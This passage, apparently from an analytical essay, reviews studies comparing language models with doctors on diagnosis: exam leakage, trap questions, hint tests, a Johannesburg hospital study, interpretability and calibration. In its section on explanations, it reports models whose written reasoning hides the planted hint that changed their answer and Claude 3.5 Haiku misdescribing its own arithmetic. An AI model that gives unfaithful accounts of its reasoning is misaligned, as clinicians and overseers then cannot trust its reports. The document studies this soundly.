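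Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for leakage more directly by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the weakest 9% of the time. Success doesn't prove that the model had seen the question, because distinctive options can give the subject away. Four drugs for the same heart rhythm, for instance, suggest a question about that rhythm. Nor does failure prove that the question was new to the model.

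Models did do better on the questions they could reconstruct, with 88.4% correct compared with 81.0% on the rest. Without the options, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%. Easier questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Suppose it does. A model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions would then gain

$$0.25 \times 7.4 \approx 1.9$$

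points on its multiple-choice score, which is small beside a score of 80 or 90%. The researchers also looked at questions that a company's larger model got right and its smaller one got wrong. If the larger models were ahead because they remembered more of the exam, they should have been especially good at reconstructing these questions. They were worse at it than usual, by 6.5 points on average.

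Leakage therefore seems to inflate the scores only a little. The estimate would be too low if models have often memorized an answer but cannot reconstruct the question. Only the companies that hold the training data could check that. Doctors have some of the same advantage, since they prepare for licensing exams with banks of practice questions.

### Questions written as traps

A model may answer a question it has never seen by falling back on a familiar method. In people, psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops a person from seeing that it doesn't fit. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions to provoke this effect. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner and shows signs that would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the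 patient was born without a brain. In another, a blood pressure reading comes from a limb the patient doesn't have. Others give a test result just past the usual cut-off for treatment, but for a patient to whom that cut-off doesn't apply. About half the questions include the option of gathering more information, which is sometimes the right answer.

Five doctors, three in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology, averaged 66% on the test. The best models were DeepSeek R1 with 52%, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 with 48%. Several models did no better than guessing. On the blood pressure question, o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

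The doctors' score shows that the traps mislead people too. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a majority of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer, yet the doctors missed a third of them. They had two hours for the 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, so some mistakes may have come from haste. Nobody gave them the same questions without the traps, so we don't know how much the traps lowered their score.

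The doctors and the models also differed in which questions they got wrong. There were 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong. DeepSeek R1 averaged 51% on those 20, almost exactly its score on the whole test, so they were no harder for the model than the other questions. It was reliably right on nine of them and reliably wrong on eight.

To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days so that the text was never quite the same. If a model gave the same answer in 12 of the 15 runs, they treated it as 80% confident. They then calculated the Brier score,

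$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect, and giving the same wrong answer all 15 times adds the maximum penalty for that question. Even the best models were overconfident, and smaller models were worse. This shows that the models' mistakes were stable, since a model that was merely guessing would have varied its answers. The study did not measure the doctors' confidence, so it can't show whether they were any more doubtful when they were wrong.

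These models are now old. Warner and colleagues included Kim's questions (the trick questions on which Grok 4 was so sensitive to order) in their 2026 suite, and all 61 models together averaged 37% on them. Many of those models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the average is weak evidence about the best ones. Kim and colleagues also accept that a doctor is unlikely to meet most of these patients. A hospital might reasonably care more about ordinary cases in which one detail changes the diagnosis.

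Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of such cases, covering 49 diseases. They took a patient's description, kept most of it, and replaced the findings that pointed to one disease with findings that pointed to a close rival. The model should then change its diagnosis. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which it doesn't, counting only pairs where it got the original right:

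$$R = \frac{\text{pairs with the original right and the old diagnosis kept}}{\text{pairs with the original right}}$$

This count excludes cases in which the model failed to identify the first disease. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and agent systems. They report that the leading ones did well on the original cases but often kept the old diagnosis after the edit. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, it overlooked the decisive finding completely.

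This result is more worrying than Bedi's, because the patient's illness has changed and missing the change could lead to the wrong treatment. The cases were hard, though, because Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom the right diagnosis and its closest alternative had started out almost equally likely. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but they were not asked to diagnose the cases, so there is no human score for comparison.

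How the researchers selected the pairs also suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. They included a pair only if at least two of three models, one of them GPT-5, agreed that the edited case pointed to the new disease. So models could often recognise the right diagnosis when someone proposed it, yet fail to reach it themselves. Mamede's second-year residents similarly had the knowledge to correct their diagnoses but didn't use it until they went back over the findings.

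### Adding one finding

Medical teachers already had a test of whether someone responds sensibly to new information. In a script concordance test, the candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one more fact and rates how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. If the possible diagnosis for the man with chest pain is shingles, the answer should be +1 or +2 on learning that his skin hurts when his shirt touches it, and 0 on learning that he is left-handed.

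Experienced doctors often disagree about how much a finding matters, so there is no single right answer. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score reflects how closely a candidate's judgments match those of a panel of experts. In the usual method, the credit for answer $a$ is

$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{n_{\max}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of panel members who chose it and $n_{\max}$ is the number who chose the most popular answer. If nine doctors chose +1 and six chose +2, a candidate gets full credit for +1, two thirds for +2 and nothing for 0.

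Scores on script concordance tests rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave one to 155 people. Students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7.

In 2025 McCoy and colleagues turned the format into a test for models, with 750 questions from ten sets. Nine of the sets had never been public, so leakage is much less of a concern than with MedQA. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) who had taken the same tests. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and GPT-4o came first with 63.6%. The published version covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the published version's main scores as 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview,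 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage. One came first, but three others did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. The reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often, and McCoy and colleagues describe the models as "failing to recognize when new information should not alter clinical hypotheses". In the shingles example, such a model would treat left-handedness as a clue. According to ICT&health's news report *Study*, McCoy concluded that the models overrate trivial details.

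The scoring favours doctors to some extent, because it measures agreement with other doctors. A model that weighed a finding more accurately than the panel did would lose marks, and the test never checks the panel's judgments against what patients turned out to have. Some of the extreme answers may also reflect a different use of the scale, since a model that takes +2 to mean "clearly more likely" will choose it more often than a doctor who takes it to mean "almost certain". Neither point explains very well why a model would revise its judgment at all when the new fact is irrelevant.

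This study is the strongest evidence in this group for the critics, because so many doctors answered the same kind of question under the same scoring. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Warner and colleagues have since run the 750 questions on newer models, but they rank the models only against one another, which doesn't show whether any now performs as well as the attending physicians.

### Starting a case with little information

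Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, withheld most of each case at first and released it in stages, as happens with a real patient. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model first gave a differential diagnosis from the patient's history. It then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment, receiving more results along the way. A model that got one stage wrong still received the information for the next.

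The models were better at giving the final diagnosis at the end of a case than at producing a differential at the beginning. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reported that the final diagnosis was correct over 90% of the time, but that every model failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper itself makes the weaker claim that the failure rate for differentials "often" exceeded 80%. Marc Succi, who led the research, called the models "pattern predictors".

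The figure of 80% depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The manual's questions ask the reader to select every option that applies. A model got full credit only if its answer included all the correct conditions and none of the incorrect ones, and Rao and colleagues counted anything less as a failure. Suppose a question lists ten conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect list is

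$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

so it would fail 80% of the time while being right about most of the conditions. The real questions vary in length and mistakes are rarely independent, but the paper's other measure points the same way. On the proportion of correct answers, differentials scored only about 8 percentage points below the comparison category, which was apparently the questions about choosing tests.

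A doctor who listed a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a strained muscle for the man with chest pain, but left out a cracked rib, would also have failed. No doctors took the test, and Rao and colleagues write that they did not design it to compare models with clinicians. They still conclude that clinicians "preserve uncertainty" while models settle too early on a single answer, but their data can't support the claim about clinicians. The best-known studies found that doctors form a few hypotheses within minutes, which is not obviously more than the models listed.

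The researchers also left reasoning settings off in the models that had them, so the results probably understate what several of the newer models can do. But the cases are public, and Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor who reviewed the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, points out that the models' training data may have included them. That would make the results overstate the models' ability. She also notes that medical students marked the answers.

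Another number from this study needs care. The researchers combined the five kinds of question into one score by plotting a model's accuracy on five axes and measuring the area of the resulting shape. That amounts to

$$S = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy on one kind of question. A model with 88% on all five would score 0.77. Grok 4's score of 0.78, one of the highest, is therefore not the share of questions it got right. Overall accuracy ranged from 81 to 90%.

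*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, describes the one comparison on real patients, in which a model's lead over two doctors was largest at emergency triage, when the least information was available. This is evidence against the reasonable expectation that models need more information than doctors.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Image classifiers provide a clear example of a shortcut in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained programs to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported excellent accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that such programs did much worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The images of infected and uninfected patients had often come from different places, and the programs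 had learned to tell the places apart, partly from the lettering on the film and the way patients were positioned, both of which a radiologist would have ignored.

Current models accept both images and text, so researchers can test them by leaving out the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer without the image, even when the question was supposed to depend on it. Their scores on such questions therefore don't prove that they can read images. Rao and colleagues found that seven of 18 image-capable models did significantly better on questions with images than on those without. But the researchers didn't repeat the image questions with the images removed, so it isn't clear how much the images helped.

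A model that answers correctly without the image is not always taking a shortcut. The accompanying text usually gives the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a doctor could often make a good guess from those. The problem arises when a model lets the text override the image, as Hatala's residents did. To detect that, a researcher has to pair an image with text that contradicts it and see which one the model follows.

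### What the results mean for the process and content readings

These results are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the process reading, on which a model can only recognise and never infers. Once Bedi and colleagues had removed the familiar answer, a model that could only look for it should have picked a wrong option nearly every time, but DeepSeek R1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues read R1's explanations for the nine trap questions on which it beat most of the doctors. R1 appeared to have followed the facts in the question to their logical consequence, and the doctors had not. The explanations may not describe how R1 reached its answers, but those answers were right on questions written to defeat recognition.

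A weaker version of the objection can still be defended, which is that models sometimes give a familiar answer that conflicts with the facts of a case, even when they could have worked out the right one. MedEinst, which tested GPT-5 among other models, is the best evidence. But the experiments with misleading earlier cases showed that doctors do the same, so this version distinguishes models from experts only if models do it more.

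These tests give more support to the content reading of the objection. Models' answers are affected by the order of the options and the presence of a familiar answer, and some models treat irrelevant facts as clues. The size of these effects varies widely between models. Shuffling the options changed GPT-5.1's score by little more than rerunning the same test did, whereas Llama 3.3 lost almost half its accuracy in Bedi's test. Hatala's residents lost about the same proportion when given a misleading story, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A critic can fairly say that a high exam score partly reflects features of exams, but should not assume that every model is equally affected.

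These results support the objection only if models are also worse than doctors in this respect. Only Kim's and McCoy's studies gave doctors the same questions, and experienced doctors did better than the models in both. In Kim's study they beat the best model by 14 points, but there were only five of them. Companies have since replaced all the models in both studies. Giving Chen's paired cases to both doctors and current models would be a better test, because researchers could count how often each kept the old diagnosis after the decisive finding had changed.

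## What written explanations and internal workings reveal

Suppose a trainee diagnoses a man's blisters as shingles and, when a supervisor asks why, replies that the rash follows a single nerve and stops at the midline. The reply shows that the trainee knows something about the disease. But the trainee may have thought of the nerve only when asked, as can happen when doctors think aloud.

Language models write fluent explanations, and *Critique of impure reason* argues that these would help doctors work out why they disagree with a model. The explanations can do this only if the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

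### Reasons people give for their choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't report what caused their choices. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

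In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". This roughly doubled the chance that they would answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice from general ideas about why anyone would make it. Such an explanation is often right, but an onlooker could give it too.

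The shoppers had no good reason for their choice, because the stockings were the same. A patient's condition normally gives the doctor real reasons for a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors invent most of their explanations.

Few researchers have checked doctors' explanations in this way. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, had British family doctors decide which imaginary patients should get cholesterol drugs. The doctors said they took into account more facts than detectably affected their decisions. LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks (2001) tested diagnosis rather than treatment in *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy and Identification of Clinical Features*. They showed trainees photographs of patients and suggested a diagnosis for each. A wrong suggestion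 made trainees more likely to give that diagnosis and to report features that supported it. A reader would have taken those features for the trainee's reasons, although the suggestion had influenced both the features reported and the diagnosis.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test models' explanations in much the same way. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the answer moves to that option, the hint probably caused the change. A faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the real causes of the answer, should then mention it. The usual score is

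$$F = \frac{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer and the text mentions the hint}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}$$

Anthropic researchers ran this test on general and scientific questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek R1 39%.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used 100 medical exam questions and added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

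| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost none |

The fall in accuracy is less alarming than it looks, because the hint was a flat statement of the answer from whoever was asking, and a student whose examiner said the answer was B might well write B. The failure to mention the hint is harder to excuse. If a doctor enters the case of the man with chest pain and adds that it is a pulled muscle, and the model agrees but cites only the ache, the doctor may mistake this for an independent opinion. Afolabi and colleagues used a keyword program to search for mentions of the hint, so they may have missed some subtle ones.

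The models did not follow every irrelevant cue. In another of Afolabi's experiments, the correct answer to all three example questions was option B. When the next question had a different correct answer, the models chose B only 1 or 2% of the time.

*Thought Branches* (2025) considers how a hint could affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The hint might lead to a visibly bad argument, or tilt many sentences slightly towards one option. In the second case, each sentence may look reasonable on its own, so a reader won't notice the tilt. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, where nobody plants a hint, but treats the two kinds of finding separately. A low score on hint tests therefore doesn't show what share of a model's everyday explanations is wrong.

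### Changing the written steps

If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, damaging that reasoning should change the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, deleted steps or replaced key words, then let the model finish. For 11 of the models, average accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

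The researchers also edited the questions. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute illness and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the written reasoning didn't reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same 73% of the time. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in almost all of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. But the result shows that the models often wrote their reasoning without accounting for a changed fact.

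Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. A decorative explanation can still be true and useful to a reader. One weakness in the evidence that it is decorative is that the models could still read the question and solve it again after the researchers damaged the steps. A doctor who lost half their notes could also work out the diagnosis again if the patient was still in the room. Most of the models were also small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

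Afolabi's team similarly blanked out the phrase in the question that each written step relied on. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, but exam cases usually contain several clues to the same disease, so a doctor would often keep the diagnosis too. The team also reports that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, the correction rate is based on only the 8 to 14 questions that each model had first got wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

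Written reasoning seems to matter more on some harder tasks. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B and tested it on 217 pairs of related maternal and child-health cases whose differing details point to different diagnoses. The model got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly. With written reasoning, it got both right in 63.6%, after the researchers prompted it to finish answers that ran out of space. The training had taught the model to reason first, which may have put direct answers at a disadvantage, but the writing probably contributed to the ten-point gain.

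Before that prompt, 94 of the 434 answers were unusable, and the score with reasoning was only 45.2%. In 75 of the 94, the unfinished text already stated a diagnosis, and the final answer matched it 67 times. So the text often showed which diagnosis the model would give, even if it didn't show why the model chose it.

### The VALID study

The boldest claim for written explanations comes from VALID, a hospital study. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, collected the records of 539 inpatients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg, including doctors' notes, blood results, scans and radiologists' reports. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of these cases and agreed on a diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and a differential. The researchers had picked 139 of the 300 largely at random, and the other 161 because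 the models and the ward doctors disagreed about them most.

Ten models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, worked from the same records. Specialists couldn't mark thousands of answers, so three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 4.1 Opus) scored them from 1 to 5 against the specialists' conclusions. The three models also scored the diagnoses the ward doctors had recorded at the time.

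GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36 for diagnosis, compared with 2.91 for the lowest-scoring model and 2.72 for the ward doctors. The markers rated 22% of the ward doctors' diagnoses a serious risk to the patient, while the rate ranged from 10% to 18% across the models. The models also scored higher on the cases picked largely at random, so the choice of disputed cases doesn't explain their advantage. But the ward doctors were treating patients in a crowded public hospital, and their notes often lacked a structured differential, which counted against them.

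Senior doctors reviewed 20 cases in which the specialists and the models disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when measured against the senior doctors' verdicts, so some of the models' apparent errors were probably the specialists' errors. The review doesn't show how often specialists are wrong, because the researchers chose the cases for the disagreement and the senior doctors had seen both sides' diagnoses.

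The researchers had accidentally first supplied the radiologists' reports as images too blurred to read. When they supplied readable copies, six of the seven models they compared scored higher, although the models had the scans themselves both times. Part of the models' performance therefore depended on a doctor having already interpreted the scan.

Bassett and colleagues ask whether the models reason like physicians or only match patterns, and admit that their study cannot really answer this. But across 3,033 answers, the reasoning and diagnosis scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. They write that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

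If a program's explanations score well when its diagnoses are correct and badly when they are wrong, that doesn't show that the explanations played any part in the diagnoses. A program could recognise diseases from surface features, then copy out the textbook reasons for whichever disease it had named. When it correctly named hepatitis B, its reasons would largely match the specialists' reasons. When it named the wrong disease, its reasons would support the wrong disease and score badly.

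Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a model reasons its way to the diagnosis, $A$ the hypothesis that it fits the explanation afterwards, and $r$ the observed correlation. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid r)}{P(A \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid R)}{P(r \mid A)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(A)}$$

The correlation supports reasoning only if it is more likely under $R$ than under $A$. Both hypotheses predict a high correlation, so observing one barely changes the odds between them.

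The marking also made the diagnosis and reasoning scores more alike, because each marker gave both. The scoring guide defines good reasoning as reasoning that matches the specialists', so an explanation for the wrong disease can hardly qualify. But elsewhere the paper states that the markers never saw the specialists' reasoning. If so, they could judge an explanation only by how well it fit the correct diagnosis, and the two scores would be even harder to separate. The markers also didn't see the patients' records, so they couldn't tell whether a finding in an explanation was real or invented.

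All three markers were among the ten models tested. *ClinDEF* (2025), another test of diagnosis by models, used separate models as judges because a model tends to favour its own answers. Bassett's team looked for such favouritism and found none, and favouritism wouldn't explain the correlation anyway. The markers also agreed more closely with the specialists' scores than a second group of specialists did, though the second group scored only 30 cases.

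Human marking would not solve the problem by itself. In one example in the paper, a specialist panel gave a model's explanation of a stroke 5 out of 5. The specialists themselves argued that the brain scan showed no bleeding, so a blocked artery was the most likely cause. The model wrote only that the images "would help rule out haemorrhage", without giving the result.

The correlation is evidence against a cruder failure, in which a model names the right disease but gives reasons that have little to do with it. To learn more, researchers would have to change a finding in the record and see whether the diagnosis and explanation also changed.

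### Following a diagnosis through a model

Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model instead of its explanations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They say a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks and is hard to interpret, so they trained a more readable network to imitate the model's calculations. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept, such as a city or a disease. The researchers then measured how much each feature contributed to later ones and drew the main links in a diagram called an attribution graph.

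The main medical case is a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure, though the prompt never named the disorder.

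The graph traced the answer through these steps:

1. The prompt activated features for the pregnancy, the pain, the headache, the high blood pressure and the liver results.
2. Together these activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
3. Features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain, became active at the same time.
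4. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two that the model gave as its likeliest answers.

The graph came from a model built to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it might have been wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To check, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for the related symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. So the model had represented a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned, and that representation helped cause its answer.

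Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that if the model had relied only on words that often occur together, the graph's links would have run straight from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances", without passing through the disease. The route Lindsey's team found is closer to an illness script. Like the doctor who suspected migraine, the model went from a few findings to a disease, and from the disease to what else to expect.

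Two of the three other cases were similar. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model's question was about a stiff neck, produced partly through features for bleeding around the brain. For a student with fever and a stiff neck, its question was about a rash, produced through features for meningitis. For a 45-year-old man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, its question was about chest pain, a good question for telling heart failure from a blocked heart artery. But features for the blocked artery received little input from his symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diseases.

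That uncertainty matters because the man of 45 resembles the man with chest pain and no rash more than the pregnant woman does. The researchers note that hers was a textbook case. They got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, medical and otherwise, and published the successes. Even in the successful cases, a graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does and doesn't show how the model selects which earlier words to use.

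The same project found a case where the model's account of its own method was false. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimated the total at about 92, the other computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But the model's explanation described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Like the explanations from the students who named Tide, it was the one anyone would expect.

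The model still got the sum right. Queloz and Beckmann argue that critics are wrong to infer from a rough rule inside a model that it doesn't understand the task, since several rough rules can combine into a reliable method. They also think that a model may use separate mechanisms to perform a task and to explain it. If so, a bad explanation is weaker evidence of a bad diagnosis in a model than in a person.

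More recent work covers more models in less detail. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory and respiratory, inside 11 open models. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled. For each group, they found a direction $\hat{v}$ in the model's internal numbers $h$ that distinguished its notes from the rest. They then pushed the model along the direction for the correct group while it classified a note:

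$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In the Qwen models, this raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points. In the Gemma models, the gain was under 2 points, and in two of them it could have been chance. When three models wrote out diagnoses in their own words, a push towards the right group added one or two correct answers per hundred, while a push towards a wrong group did harm.

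These results suggest that models other than Claude also use internal representations of disease. But a group like "circulatory" is much broader than a diagnosis. Discharge notes also normally state what the patient had, so the models may have been representing what they read more than diagnosing the patient.

### What this means for the objection

The preeclampsia case is evidence against a simple version of the process reading, in which a model goes straight from the words of a case to an answer. A critic can reply that the model only recognised a disease and recalled its symptoms, without weighing competing hypotheses. That description is fair, but it also fits much of what experts do in their own field. Better evidence that models can infer still comes from altered exam questions, with some support from the gain in *MamaReason*.

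Unfaithful explanations don't distinguish models from experts, since people also misreport the causes of their choices. Nobody seems to have given doctors and models the same hint test, so we don't know which would do worse. The results so far are a reason to distrust a model's account of itself, but they don't prove that its diagnoses come from an inferior process.

The evidence on the content reading is mixed. The findings that mattered most in the model were pregnancy and blood pressure, which a doctor would also rely on to suspect preeclampsia. The graph doesn't show whether the model represented why the disease disturbs vision, so it leaves open whether models have causal knowledge. But in Afolabi's test, one sentence with no medical content outweighed the patient's findings about three quarters of the time or more.

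None of this would change Searle's mind, because he would still regard a program that represents preeclampsia as only a program. Queloz and Beckmann define "understanding" more practically. They say a model understands a case when its answer comes from internal mechanisms that reflect how the relevant facts are connected and that would stay reliable in similar cases. Researchers can test for this, but they have done so for only a handful of medical cases, mostly simple ones. A doctor on a ward can't run such a test, but can check each finding in the model's explanation against the patient.

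## Does confidence track accuracy, in doctors and in models?

A doctor on a busy ward can't check every finding in every explanation, so they need to know which answers to doubt. The monitoring reading of the objection assumes that experts can tell when they may be wrong and models can't. Researchers can test both assumptions by asking doctors and models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis, then checking whether the diagnoses they rated higher were more often correct.

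### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated doctor is 70% sure, the diagnosis is right about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* explains that psychologists make much the same distinction. They call a general tendency to report high or low confidence "metacognitive bias", and the ability to tell one's correct decisions from one's mistakes "metacognitive sensitivity". Most people are somewhat overconfident but can often recognise their errors.

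Suppose two diagnosticians, A and B, each see ten patients and diagnose seven correctly. A reports 70% confidence every time. B reports 95% confidence in the seven correct diagnoses and 75% in the three wrong ones.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group, the researcher takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

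$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. A has only one group, with no gap, so the ECE is 0. B has two:

$$0.7 \times |1 - 0.95| + 0.3 \times |0 - 0.75| = 0.26$$

The Brier score, the average squared gap that Kim and colleagues used for their trap questions, is lower, and so better, for B:

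$$B_A = \frac{7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2}{10} = 0.21 \qquad B_B = \frac{7 \times 0.05^2 + 3 \times 0.75^2}{10} \approx 0.17$$

For discrimination, the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers have confidence above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

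$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

| | A | B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which diagnoses are wrong. B is badly calibrated, but a colleague who knew B's habits could catch all three mistakes by giving a second opinion whenever B was less than 80% sure. The Brier score favours B because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. But a patient who took B's 75% at face value would be badly misled.

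A's perfect calibration also depends on the patients. If the next ten are harder and A gets only four right, still with 70% confidence, the ECE rises to 0.30 even though A has not changed. A hospital may therefore learn little about A's calibration on the next set of cases from a low error on one set.

### Doctors on difficult cases

In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues tested 72 final-year medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. Each person read nine difficult cases and listed possible diagnoses for each. A list counted as correct if it included the patient's actual disease. To measure confidence, the researchers asked how likely the person would be to seek help with the case at that point.

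The faculty got 50% of the cases right and the residents 44%. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), the descriptions often left out results that would have settled the matter, such as a biopsy. The faculty's confidence matched their correctness in 64% of cases, meaning that they were right and didn't want help, or were wrong and did. Since they were right half the time, they would have matched in 50% of cases by tossing a coin. A statistic called kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

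$$\kappa = \frac{0.64 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.28$$

The published values for how well confidence tracked accuracy were 0.285 for faculty, 0.227 for residents and 0.349 for students. The students' confidence tracked accuracy best because they knew the cases were far too hard for them.

When the faculty misjudged themselves, they were usually too cautious. Only 36% of their mismatches were cases they got wrong without wanting help. These percentages imply that they wanted help with about three quarters of the cases they got wrong and nearly half of those they got right. Wanting help therefore predicted errors better than guessing, with an AUC of roughly 0.64, but would miss about a quarter of them. It is also an imperfect measure of doubt, because a careful doctor may be fairly sure and still ask a colleague.

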